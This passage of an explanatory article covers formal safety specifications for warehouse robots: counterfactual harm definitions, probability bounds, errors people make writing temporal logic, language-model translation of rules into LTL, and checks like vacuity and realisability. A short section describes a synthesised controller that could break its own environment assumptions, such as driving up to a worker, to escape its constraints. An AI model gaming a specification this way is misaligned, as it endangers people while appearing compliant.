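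These 60 runs come from a sample, so they give an estimate and not a proof. With 95% confidence, the probability in the model is between about 46 and 77 per million, which is still under the limit. A sample of 10,000 runs would probably have contained at most one such case, too few to show whether the probability is under the limit.

The formula tracks individuals, so a run counts against the robot if the robot injures Ben when the forklift would otherwise have injured Ann. However, the formula records only whether anyone is harmed, so a run with one bruise counts the same as a run with ten deaths. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training policies to avoid such harm, defines a harm rate and a harm value. The harm rate is the share of people who do worse under the chosen action than under an alternative, and the harm value is the expected size of their loss.

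The formula also doesn't include the period the risk covers, because that period depends on how long a run lasts. If a run is one eight-hour shift, a warehouse with three shifts a day has 1,095 runs a year. A risk of 10⁻⁴ per run is then about 10% per year.

### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

Doing nothing is safe for a robot parked on a shelf, but for one rolling down a ramp towards a worker, it may mean continuing to roll. If the controller could have steered away but drives into the worker instead, the formula doesn't count the injury, because the worker would also have been hurt if the robot had done nothing. The engineer could make this injury count by defining DoNothing as a robot that nobody ever switched on.

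That change doesn't help with rescues. Suppose a worker collapses and the robot drives past with a defibrillator on board. The worker would have died without the robot too, so the death doesn't count, even if the warehouse bought the robot to deliver defibrillators. The manager would need a separate requirement, such as a 99% chance that the defibrillator arrives within two minutes.

The 90 excused runs may also include some in which the robot itself did the damage. If it runs over a worker one second before a forklift would have, the run counts as excused because the worker would have been hit anyway. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a military version of this problem in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A drone has to choose between two neighbouring camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died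 either way, but most people would say that the drone harmed them.

Beckers and colleagues propose a definition that handles such cases. It gives each outcome a utility for the person concerned and sets a default utility, roughly what that person was entitled to expect. An action harms the person if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

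The second condition uses a technical definition of causation that lets us hold some facts as they actually were. In the forklift case, the forklift did not hit the worker, because the robot reached the worker first. If we remove the robot but still assume the forklift does not hit the worker, the worker is unhurt, so the robot caused the injury.

In one of their own examples, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary vehicle. The car will crash in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, who would have suffered worse injuries if it had done nothing. Under the definition, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, a term they reserve for cases where the alternative would have been no worse. Bob replies that if the car had taken a third option and alerted him, he would have swerved and avoided any injury.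 If he is right and the model includes this option, the harm was strict.

| Case | ARIA formula, compared with doing nothing | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hits a worker just before a forklift would have | Doesn't count | Harm |
| Robot with a defibrillator passes a collapsed worker | Doesn't count | Harm if workers can expect the robot to help |
| Car hits a fence to avoid a worse crash | Doesn't count | Harm, but strict only if a better option existed |
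| Idle robot blocks a fire exit and traps someone | Never counts, since the robot is doing nothing | Harm if people can expect a clear exit |

The second case depends on the default utility. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about. But somebody has to choose the default, and a company could weaken its specification by choosing a low one.

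Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead compare an action with a default action, as the ARIA formula does. They object that under the rival definition, an action can lower someone's utility below the default in cases nobody would want to call harm. Beckers and colleagues answer that if harm is measured against a default action, the default action itself can never be harmful, so a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction would have done no harm. The fire exit example has the same problem, which matters more for a machine because a robot that copies the baseline passes automatically.

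For the warehouse, it is probably better to keep the ARIA formula for its simplicity and add separate rules for exits and rescues. Deciding whether one event caused another is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect little trouble in practice because they assume models with few variables, but that assumption doesn't fit a million simulated shifts. A later edition of Dalrymple's plan mentions another option, regret, which measures how far an action fell short of the best one available and would therefore count a missed rescue.

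### What the data cannot settle

All of these definitions compare what happened with what would have happened, and nobody can observe both. Suppose the warehouse records a very large number of shifts, some with the robot and some without. Harm occurs in 150 per million shifts with the robot and 100 per million without it. If the robot's 150 cases include all 100 that would have happened anyway, it causes new harm in 50 shifts per million and passes the ARIA test. If they include none, it causes new harm in 150 and fails. The records fit both possibilities. A world model produces a single figure, such as 60, only because its author made assumptions about which cases overlap, and no experiment can test those directly.

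Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, raise this objection about medical treatments and add that counting who does better and who does worse can rank three options in a circle. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can have no treatment, weak antibiotics or strong antibiotics. Outcomes are ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

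| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for five-sixths |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for one-sixth |

Comparing treatments two at a time can lead in a circle. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. Similarly, a company that compares each new version of its robot only with the previous one could approve every update and end up with a robot that, compared with the first version, harms more people than it helps. The ARIA formula avoids this by comparing every controller with the same baseline.

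Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which randomised trials can estimate and which always give a consistent ranking. In the warehouse, if every harm counts equally, this means comparing 150 with 100 and concluding that the robot makes things worse. But the result depends heavily on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud show that changing the scores can produce any ranking of the three treatments, even when the six outcomes stay in the same order. An average also lets the people a robot saves cancel out the people it injures, which the ARIA formula prevents.

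### Chance and unknown behaviour

A probability bound needs a probability for everything that can happen, including what people do. Take a robot that fails to stop in time on 2% of the occasions when a worker steps in front of it. If workers do this on 1% of trips, the risk is

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or 0.02% per trip, well within the manager's 0.1%. But the 1% may come from records made before the robot arrived. Once workers learn that it stops for them, they may step out more often to save time. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about human drivers, who may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

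The engineer can avoid the guess by assigning no probabilities to the worker's movements, as in the grid model, and requiring the bound to hold however the worker moves. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The verifier must then cover the case where a worker steps out on every trip, which raises the risk a hundredfold to 2%, and the robot fails the check. The engineer can also give a range. If workers step out on between 0.5% and 5% of trips, the worst case is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%, and the robot just passes.

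The engineer also has to decide what the unknown worker can see. Suppose the robot picks the left or right side of the aisle at random. A worker who chooses a side in advance gets in its way half the time, but one who first sees which side the robot picked can get in its way every time.

The same distinction applies to working conditions. Suppose the risk per trip is 0.01% by day and 0.5% at night, and one trip in ten is at night. The average is

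0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.059%

which meets the 0.1% limit, although night workers face five times that limit. Dalrymple's 2024 plan asks for a bound that holds in every plausible set of starting conditions, and this robot would fail it.

### Allowing for errors in the model

Every probability so far is relative to the world model, which may itself be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple allowance for this. If a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least

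(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 10,000, this is about 0.90. If each step lasts one second, a proof that the robot never hits anyone gives only about 90% assurance over a period of less than three hours. Over an eight-hour shift of 28,800 steps, the assurance falls to about 75%.

The true figure may be much better, because the calculation treats every error in the model as a violation. A worker who walks slightly faster than the model allows usually gets across the aisle unhurt. Even so, because of this allowance, a very small limit in a specification may mean little. To support a limit of 10⁻⁴ over 10,000 steps in this way, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁸, or one error in roughly three years of continuous operation. The engineer can't derive ε from the model and has to estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with what happens in the building.

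### Who should set the number

Logic can't determine whether a risk of 10⁻⁴ is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Under the 2024 plan, groups of stakeholders would discuss acceptable risks and decide whether to deploy a system, aiming for benefits to exceed risks on average. That aim doesn't specify who gets the benefits. For example, faster deliveries help the company and its customers, while the people in the aisle bear the risk.

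Ammann's 2026 plan treats choosing the number as a separate research problem. The problem includes finding out what risks people accept, combining their answers when information about their views is incomplete, and reaching a result that the people affected consider legitimate. The plan suggests using tools such as social choice theory, which studies ways of combining individual preferences into a group decision, and mathematical models of bargaining.

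The allowed risk can depend as much on how people's answers are combined as on the answers themselves. Suppose the manager would accept a risk of one in 1,000 per year that the robot injures someone, and the workers would accept one in 100,000. The ordinary average is about one in 2,000, which is close to the manager's figure and 50 times what the workers accept. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is one in 10,000. Using the strictest answer gives the workers their figure, but it also allows one person who answers "zero" to prevent the robot from ever operating.

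People also need to hear the risk in terms they can judge. A worker who agrees to "one in 10,000 per shift" may not realise that this allows a 10% chance of an injury in the warehouse every year.

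## What the person writing the specification has to understand

A verifier proves or refutes the formula it receives, whether or not that formula expresses what its author meant. Writing the formula also takes more work than checking it. Rozier's *Specification* (2016) describes a project on automated air traffic control in which people spent over 100 hours preparing the formal model and its specifications, while the model checker ran for less than 10. A later study of a more complex version took over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 checks averaging about five minutes each, or roughly 135 hours of computing.

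Greenman and colleagues began studying the errors people make in LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

### Reading formulas and writing them

Greenman and colleagues collected answers to questions about LTL in four rounds. In the first, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions and answered each other's, while software gave priority to the questions that caused disagreement. The researchers turned the most revealing questions into a test, which they gave to 57 students the next year. They then gave parts of it to 29 researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods. Finally, 11 students took a version of it while explaining their reasoning aloud. The table shows the share of wrong translations in the last three rounds.

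| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| From English to a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The questions were short and concerned only three lights on a panel or three features of a locomotive, so longer specifications might produce more errors. But Greenman and colleagues had picked questions that earlier students got wrong, so the rates probably overstate how often people fail on an ordinary formula. The gap between the two rows is more informative than either row alone, because it shows that people find it harder to write a formula than to read one. The verifier checks the formula they write.

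The commonest mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". Suppose the manager wants the robot never to move again after a collision, which is G(collision → G stopped), and the engineer writes

G(collision → stopped)

The trace "driving; stopped, collision; driving" satisfies the engineer's formula because the robot is stationary in the one state that records the collision, even though it then drives away. In the test, every question that asked for a formula got at least one answer with a missing "always", either at the start of the formula or inside it.

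Strong until caused the most trouble in reading. The formula

at_dock U charged

fails if the charger is broken and the robot waits at the dock for ever, but about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud read U as if it were the weak form. Two of the researchers did too. An author with this misconception writes a rule that is stricter than intended. A model checker will often expose that by rejecting a harmless policy, whereas it will happily approve a policy under a rule with a missing "always".

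Other people read until as exclusive, meaning that the first condition must stop when the second begins. Under

motor_on U at_bay

the motor may keep running after the robot arrives, so the trace "motor on; motor on, at the bay" satisfies the formula even if the robot goes on pushing against the loading bay. An author who wants the motor off at that moment has to write motor_on U (at_bay ∧ ¬motor_on). English encourages the mistake. In the slides of a talk, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, compare "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" with "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full". The first sentence suggests that the motor then goes off. The second merely permits the robot to leave.

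People also put conditions in the wrong state. Suppose the robot tests its brakes while standing still, and must not be driving in the state after a failed test. The right formula is G ¬(test_failed ∧ X driving). Without the X it becomes

G ¬(test_failed ∧ driving)

and the trace "standing; standing, test failed; driving" satisfies it. The robot sets off with bad brakes, and the rule could never have stopped it, because the robot is always stationary during a test. Several people in the study wrote "x and y" where they needed "x, and then y in the next state". Others assumed that the right-hand side of an implication applied one state later than the left.

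The table counts the answers that showed each mistake in the last three rounds together.

| Mistake | Judging a trace (728 answers) | Formula to English (427) | English to formula (398) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" left out or wrongly added | 4 | 22 | 64 |
| Strong until read as weak | 40 | 34 | 2 |
| Until read as exclusive | 11 | 21 | 0 |
| Condition in the wrong state | 8 | 24 | 17 |

People misused until in ways that Greenman and colleagues classified under other headings, so the low numbers for it in the last column don't show that people could write it. One common attempt at "the light stays on until it goes off" was G red U ¬red. If the light is on at the start, the G requires it to stay on forever, but the U requires it to go off eventually, so the formula can hold only if the light is off in the first state.

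Experts share another misconception, which concerns "eventually". Suppose a shop assistant must issue a refund exactly once. The formula

F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund)

looks right, but the trace "refund; refund; nothing" satisfies it. The F is free to pick out the second refund, after which no more occur, and the formula doesn't restrict what came before. The correct version is ¬refund U (refund ∧ X G ¬refund). Fifteen students and two researchers in formal methods made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

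Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English or misleading notation rather than a misunderstanding of logic. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on, and 19 answers were correct for an unintended reading. One language in the study writes the operator X as "after", and several students used it as English does, to join two events, as in "red after not red". The software accepted this as a valid formula with a different meaning. The board that oversees the language agreed to make such formulas errors.

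### Judging what a specification permits

Before approving a specification, a manager has to not only translate the formula correctly but also decide whether every behaviour it allows would be acceptable, which means considering all its traces at once. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this skill on 62 people using a simple grid version of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the stationary red players. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, and chose one of three answers for each: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it.

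Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants leaned toward answering "valid". More often than not, they were right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed a loss. In a safety review, this bias is worse than the opposite one, because rejecting a good specification wastes some time, while approving a bad one can put a robot in the aisle with a worker.

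Siu and colleagues expected a friendlier layout to help. Each participant saw specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. People said they preferred the text, but the layout had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. A manager who reads "always, between steps 0 and 30, the distance is greater than 1" still has to imagine every route that the sentence allows.

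People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, though scores varied widely. The 13 people who rated themselves familiar with the subject were very confident, and equally so when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that these experts may be more practised at constructing rules than at finding ways round them. The group is small, but its overconfidence is consistent with published work in the field. Of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications, Siu and colleagues found none that had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

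In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to teach people to look for exceptions. They gave 55 participants a similar game and divided most of them into three groups. One group only judged whether each specification was valid. People in the other two groups first had to draw routes that obeyed the specification. They needed three winning routes to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, a program also rejected any route that broke the specification.

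| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% ± 13% |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% |

The overall figure of 65% ± 15% is not clearly an improvement on 45%, because this test offered only two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The differences between the groups were not significant, but each group had only 13 to 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who gave up, too few to detect a gain of five points reliably. Drawing routes may still help, but it roughly doubled the time people took.

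Of the routes drawn without feedback, 34% broke the specification the participant was supposed to follow. Yet even people who could draw correct routes approved bad specifications. Three winning routes show that the robot can win, but not whether the specification also allows it to lose. One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and asked whether the rules left it any way to do so. Somebody reviewing the aisle rule could likewise imagine a robot that tries to hit a worker while obeying every formula.

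### Writing specifications for working controllers

All these tests used invented puzzles, and most participants had no software to check their answers. In *Using Reactive Synthesis* (2023), Ma’ayan and Maoz studied a task closer to engineering. They followed 20 final-year computer science students for a semester as they worked in pairs to write specifications for a patrolling robot, a robot vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction. A tool then generated a controller from each specification, a technique called reactive synthesis. The students had programming experience, and more than half already worked as software engineers, but they were new to formal methods. They had analysis tools and could run their controllers in simulation. They saved 599 versions of 88 specifications.

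Of these versions, 12% were unrealizable, meaning that no controller could meet every requirement in the specification regardless of what its surroundings did. The share among all attempts was probably higher, since students could repair a specification before saving it. One team required that cars at the junction would eventually drive. The tool reported that this was impossible because the specification allowed fog to last forever. The team added an assumption that the fog would always clear at some point, but the tool then found that endless roadworks would also block the cars. After the team ruled those out, the tool found that fog and roadworks could alternate and still block the cars.

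Some students had trouble telling which statements were requirements on the controller and which were assumptions about its surroundings. Confusing the two can produce a specification that passes the check and still fails in use. A synthesised controller has to meet its requirements only while the assumptions hold, so if it can make an assumption false, it may no longer have to meet them. In the warehouse, suppose the engineer assumes that nobody is ever within two cells of the robot. The robot can break that assumption by driving up to a worker, after which the specification no longer restricts it. One team had written that an engine fault disappears in the same state in which the robot reaches its starting point. But the surroundings can't depend on a position the robot hasn't reached yet, so the fault had to disappear one state later.

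Ready-made patterns didn't always help. One team couldn't tell whether "P becomes true after Q" meant that P holds for one state or forever, and whether P starts to hold in the current state or the next. Some teams gave up on the patterns and used constructs they found easier to understand.

Every team found bugs in specifications that had passed the tool's checks and that the students had believed correct. Some bugs appeared only in rare situations, so the students noticed them after many simulated runs. The study covered ten teams from one university, using one tool and no comparison group, so it can't show how common each error is among engineers. It does show that people can make these mistakes even with proper software. The tool caught contradictions but couldn't detect a consistent formula that meant the wrong thing.

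### Practice, and judging examples instead

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that the same researchers have since built from the catalogue of misconceptions. The tutor generates multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a known mistake. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", which is G(engine → F headlight), one wrong option drops the G and another drops the F. A learner who picks a wrong option sees a trace that shows how it differs from the correct formula. After at least five errors, the tutor explains the misconception that best accounts for them, and it selects later questions to exercise the learner's weak points.

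By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. As in the written tests, the most common mistakes were about an "always" that wasn't there, and these made up 29% of the errors. The error rate isn't comparable with the earlier 47%, because choosing a formula is easier than composing one, and the tutor deliberately asks about things the learner has got wrong. Prasad and colleagues describe how the tutor works and how people used it, but they don't compare its users with learners who practised in other ways.

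Another approach is to have people judge examples instead of reading formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), start with several candidate formulas for one English sentence and show the user traces that some candidates allow and others forbid. The user accepts or rejects each trace, and a candidate is eliminated after two mismatches with the user's judgements. In their experiments, novices did as well as people trained in LTL. According to the slides of the 2026 talk, participants with almost no knowledge of LTL made a median of 8 judgements with three candidates and 13 with nine.

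This result fits the earlier ones. In the grid games, people had to search an enormous set of behaviours for a bad one, and they tended to stop too early. Here a program does the searching, and the person only decides whether one trace is acceptable, which a warehouse worker may do better than a logician. But a trace is made of propositions, and nobody can judge "robot in the aisle, nobody else there" without knowing how the system determines that nobody else is there.

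### What the author has to know

An author can use the tutor to practise the operators. The questions below are about the particular system, so the author has to answer them for every rule.

- **What does each proposition measure?** Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Rick Vinter in which trained computer scientists reasoned less strictly about specifications that mentioned real things, because they fell back on what they knew of those things. The name person_in_aisle invites this. In the warehouse it means only that a detector reported somebody there.
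- **Which states does each condition cover?** A missing "always" and a misplaced X both change the answer. For every condition, the author should be able to say whether it applies now, in the next state, or from now on, and how long a step lasts.
- **What does the formula leave unconstrained?** The running motor and the second refund were both allowed because no part of the formula mentioned them. The author should look for the worst trace that still satisfies the formula, since a few good ones prove very little.
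- **What may the environment do?** The fog at the junction could last for ever until the students ruled it out. The author needs to know who controls each proposition, whether a strong until makes the robot responsible for somebody else's action, and whether the robot could break an assumption itself.
- **Which reading of the English is right?** "Turn on" and "until" each have two ordinary meanings, and only the manager knows which one the rule needs.
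- **What period does a risk bound cover?** None of these studies tested how well people understand probability bounds, but the author still has to say whether a limit applies to a trip, a shift or a year.

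## Translating a request with a language model and checking the result

A manager who doesn't want to learn temporal logic can describe a rule in English and have a language model write the formula. The model may get the formula wrong, as people often do, and the manager may be unable to read it. Several checks can find mistakes in a formula, and they work the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

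### From English to a formula

Suppose the manager types, "When the alarm sounds, stay stopped until someone resets you." A translation system first looks for the phrases that state basic facts: "the alarm sounds", "stay stopped" and "someone resets you". It replaces them with placeholders, which leaves "when p₁, p₂ until p₃". Researchers call this step lifting. The system then grounds the placeholders by matching each one to a proposition that the warehouse's sensors and programs can evaluate, here alarm, stopped and reset. Finally it builds the formula. To do so it has to decide that "when" means every time, that the robot needs a step in which to react, and that the until should be weak:

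G(alarm → X(stopped W reset))

A mistake at any step makes the result wrong. If the building has both a fire alarm and a low-battery alarm, the system could write a well-formed formula about the wrong alarm.

Cosler, Hahn and colleagues published an early system of this kind, nl2spec, in 2023. As Newcomb and Ochoa explain in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), nl2spec prompts a language model for both the formula and a list that pairs fragments of the English with fragments of the formula. If the list pairs "until someone resets you" with a strong until, the user can correct that entry and have the model try again, without rewriting the whole formula.

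*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces scores showing that a user's corrections greatly improved nl2spec's translations of 36 hard sentences. With OpenAI's Codex model, nl2spec got 44% right at the first attempt and 86% after corrections. With GPT-3.5, it went from 33% to 58%. The user still has to recognise a wrong fragment, which takes some knowledge of the logic. The sentences also named their propositions explicitly, as in "grant 0 and grant 1", so nl2spec had little lifting or grounding to do.

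### How often the translation is right

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tests the steps separately on three sets of artificial sentences, one of them about a warehouse. In one sentence, a robot has to take a "long chair" to the loading dock, and the system must match that phrase to the object labelled "bench" in the world model.

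Building the formula was easier than grounding the phrases. When English and colleagues supplied the placeholders, nl2spec running on GPT-4.1-mini got about 90% of the formulas right, and NL2TL, which uses a small T5 model trained for the task, got all of them right. GPT-4.1-mini was also good at finding the phrases. But in the warehouse test, the best combination of model and prompt grounded only 34% of the phrases correctly, and it grounded every phrase correctly in only 13% of sentences, even though the prompt included the full description of the warehouse's objects and actions.

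With the steps combined, accuracy ranged from 26% to 60%, depending on the system and the set of sentences. Even these figures may be too high, because eight of the nine are identical to the results of another test in the same study, which a wrong formula can pass. In that test, a formula only has to accept one allowed trace and reject one forbidden trace.

In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) removed grounding from the main test by telling the models which propositions to use. They gave seven models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 447 sentences, most of them from Greenman and colleagues' work on human errors. A model checker then tested whether each formula was logically equivalent to the reference, and on average only 24% were. About half of the outputs weren't legal formulas, and in many of the rest an operator covered too much or too little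 of the formula.

The models did much better when Danso and colleagues had them write Python code that assembles the formula one operator at a time. They report two figures for the best models with this method, 61% and 72%. In a smaller test on 56 of the sentences, the newer Claude 4.5 got 46% to 54% right, depending on the prompt. It got 38% to 59% right on 56 security requirements, such as rules for when a user must log in again.

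A program can guarantee that a language model writes a syntactically correct formula by blocking every symbol that the grammar doesn't allow next. Andresel and colleagues' tool, LTLGuard, does this for small models that a company can run on its own computers, and also adds solved examples similar to the request to the prompt. With various combinations of these aids, the share of syntactically correct formulas from one model, Mistral 7B, rose from 10% to as much as 93%. The share with the right meaning rose from 7% to 40% at best.

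LTLGuard did better with Qwen2.5-14B, translating 75% of nl2spec's 36 hard sentences correctly. But the tool's stored examples included the same patterns as 15 of those sentences, and when Andresel and colleagues removed those examples, the score fell to 50%. Some of the remaining errors were reasonable readings of ambiguous English, and counting them as correct raised the score to 64%. One ambiguous sentence was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually," which could apply when at least one of a and b is false, or only when both are. The tool followed whichever reading its stored example used. A company could use stored examples to set its own conventions, but one bad example would then affect many formulas.

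The newest models in these studies did best. Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times, with the models choosing their own propositions. They then judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%, Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 69% and GPT 5-mini 63%. With only 15 requirements, each accounts for almost seven percentage points, so the order of the top few models is weak evidence of which is better.

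The choice of requirement mattered more than the choice of model. Average first-try success ranged from 17% to 100%, and it didn't follow the difficulty that Newcomb and Ochoa had estimated. One "hard" requirement, about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, got a perfect score because its wording maps directly onto "until". The worst result came from a "medium" one, which allows manual override except under two special conditions. GPT 5-mini translated it along these lines:

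G((automatic ∧ ¬special₁ ∧ ¬special₂) → X override_allowed)

This formula requires override to be available in some cases but doesn't prohibit it in any. If a special condition holds, the left-hand side is false, so the formula is satisfied even if the system allows override. Under another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else could listen. Models often wrote a rule for the speaker but omitted one for the listeners, or the reverse.

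| Study | Models | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, and a trained T5 | Whole translation, including grounding | 26% to 60% |
| Danso and colleagues, main test | GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Equivalent to the reference, with propositions supplied | 24% on average |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Matches an expert's reading of a hard sentence | 50% without overlapping examples |
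| Newcomb and Ochoa | Six, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Correct in the researchers' judgement, first attempt | 63% to 83% by model |

The most recent models in any of these tests are GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, none of which is still at the frontier. Current models would probably score higher, but how much higher is hard to guess because the tests use such different criteria for correctness, and the best scores come from the test that excluded grounding.

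The checks below rely on ordinary solvers rather than a second language model, because solvers can determine exactly whether a trace satisfies a formula. Danso and colleagues tested language models on this task, which is simpler than judging whether a formula correctly translates a request. Even with the interface that gave the best average results, the models accepted 19% of the traces that broke the formula and rejected 22% of those that satisfied it.

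### Can any trace satisfy the formula?

The cheapest check is satisfiability, which asks whether at least one trace makes the formula true. If none does, the requirements contradict each other or somebody has mistranslated one. Andresel and colleagues tried LTLGuard on three sentences: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Together they become

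G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

The last requirement requires a request, the first then requires a grant, and the middle one forbids that grant. The solver reports that no trace satisfies all three, and it can also return an unsatisfiable core, a small set of requirements that conflict. Here the core contains all three. Without the last one, for example, a trace with no requests would satisfy the other two.

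The check can also catch a bad translation, as when Andresel and colleagues reworded the second sentence as "no request shall be granted". The model turned this into G ¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. That contradicts F request, so the solver again found a conflict, and the core pointed to the faulty formula. When the second sentence was instead "requests are never granted", one version of the tool translated each sentence correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". Many traces satisfy the result, so the solver would miss the conflict between the requirements.

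A satisfiability solver uses only what the formulas state, so the check should include facts about the warehouse along with the rules. For example, the solver will accept F(at_shelf ∧ at_bay), which requires the robot to be in two places at once, unless the engineer adds G ¬(at_shelf ∧ at_bay).

The engineer should run the same check on the formula's negation. If no trace satisfies the negation, then every trace satisfies the formula, and it forbids nothing. Suppose the robot patrols the aisle, and the manager wants it to come back after every visit. The formula

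G(in_aisle → F in_aisle)

looks plausible, but "eventually" includes the present moment, so a robot that is in the aisle has already satisfied it. The formula needs X F in place of F.

### Can the system satisfy it, whatever happens around it?

A satisfiable formula may still be impossible to obey, because the satisfying trace may depend on people cooperating. To check realisability, a stricter condition, the engineer divides the propositions into those the system controls and those its surroundings control. The formula is realisable if some controller, choosing its outputs based on the inputs so far, can make it true for every possible sequence of inputs.

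Suppose the robot has a horn, and the manager wants it to sound exactly one step before anyone enters the aisle. Writing ↔ for "exactly when", an engineer might try

G(horn ↔ X person_in_aisle)

Some traces satisfy this, but no controller can guarantee it, since the robot would have to predict what people do next. Replacing ↔ with → removes the ban on false alarms:

G(X person_in_aisle → horn)

The formula is now realisable, because a robot can satisfy it by sounding its horn all day. A realisability check shows only that some controller exists, so it is worth looking at the one the tool finds.

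The answer also depends on the order of moves within each step. Suppose the robot must enter the aisle at some point and never share it, and the engineer assumes that the aisle is empty of people infinitely often. If the controller sees where people are before it chooses the robot's position for that step, the robot can wait for an empty aisle and go in. It can also leave in the same step that somebody enters, which a real robot could not do. If the robot and the people move at the same time, which is closer to how the real robot works, the requirement is unrealisable because no controller can rule out somebody stepping in just as the robot does.

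When a formula fails this check, a tool can produce a counterstrategy, which is behaviour by the surroundings that prevents any controller from satisfying the formula. The fog that never lifted in Ma'ayan and Maoz's traffic-light exercise is an example. The time the check takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so many tools accept only restricted kinds of formula.

### Does it hold only because nothing happened?

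Once the engineer has a policy and a world model, a verifier can check the formula against them. A pass can still be worthless. Consider the simple rule "whenever the alarm sounds, stop":

G(alarm → stopped)

If someone has disconnected the alarm, or the engineer forgot to include it in the world model, `alarm` is never true and the formula holds no matter how the robot drives. Verification engineers call this vacuous satisfaction.

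To detect it, they replace part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and run the verifier again. Replacing stopped with "false" gives G(alarm → false), which is the same as G ¬alarm. If the verifier proves this too, the alarm never sounds in the model, and the original proof doesn't show whether the robot stops. If the verifier can't prove it, the counterexample is a trace in which the alarm sounds, and the manager can see in that trace that the robot is stopped when it does.

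Vacuity is common in practice. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, who verified hardware at IBM, reported in 1997 that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the design's environment.

In the warehouse, some vacuous passes would be harmless. To check the rule G ¬(in_aisle ∧ person_in_aisle) for vacuity, the engineer can replace either fact with "true". If the verifier then proves G ¬in_aisle, the robot always takes the long route, which is an acceptable way to obey the rule. If it proves G ¬person_in_aisle, nobody ever enters the aisle in the model, and the engineer needs to fix the model. The tool reports vacuity in both cases, so a person has to decide whether the pass is harmless.

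The same problem affects rules that a program checks during operation. If an alarm is disconnected, the logs show no violations for months because the alarm rule never applies. A monitor that also counts how often each rule applied would show zero for the alarm rule, and someone could then test the alarm.

### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

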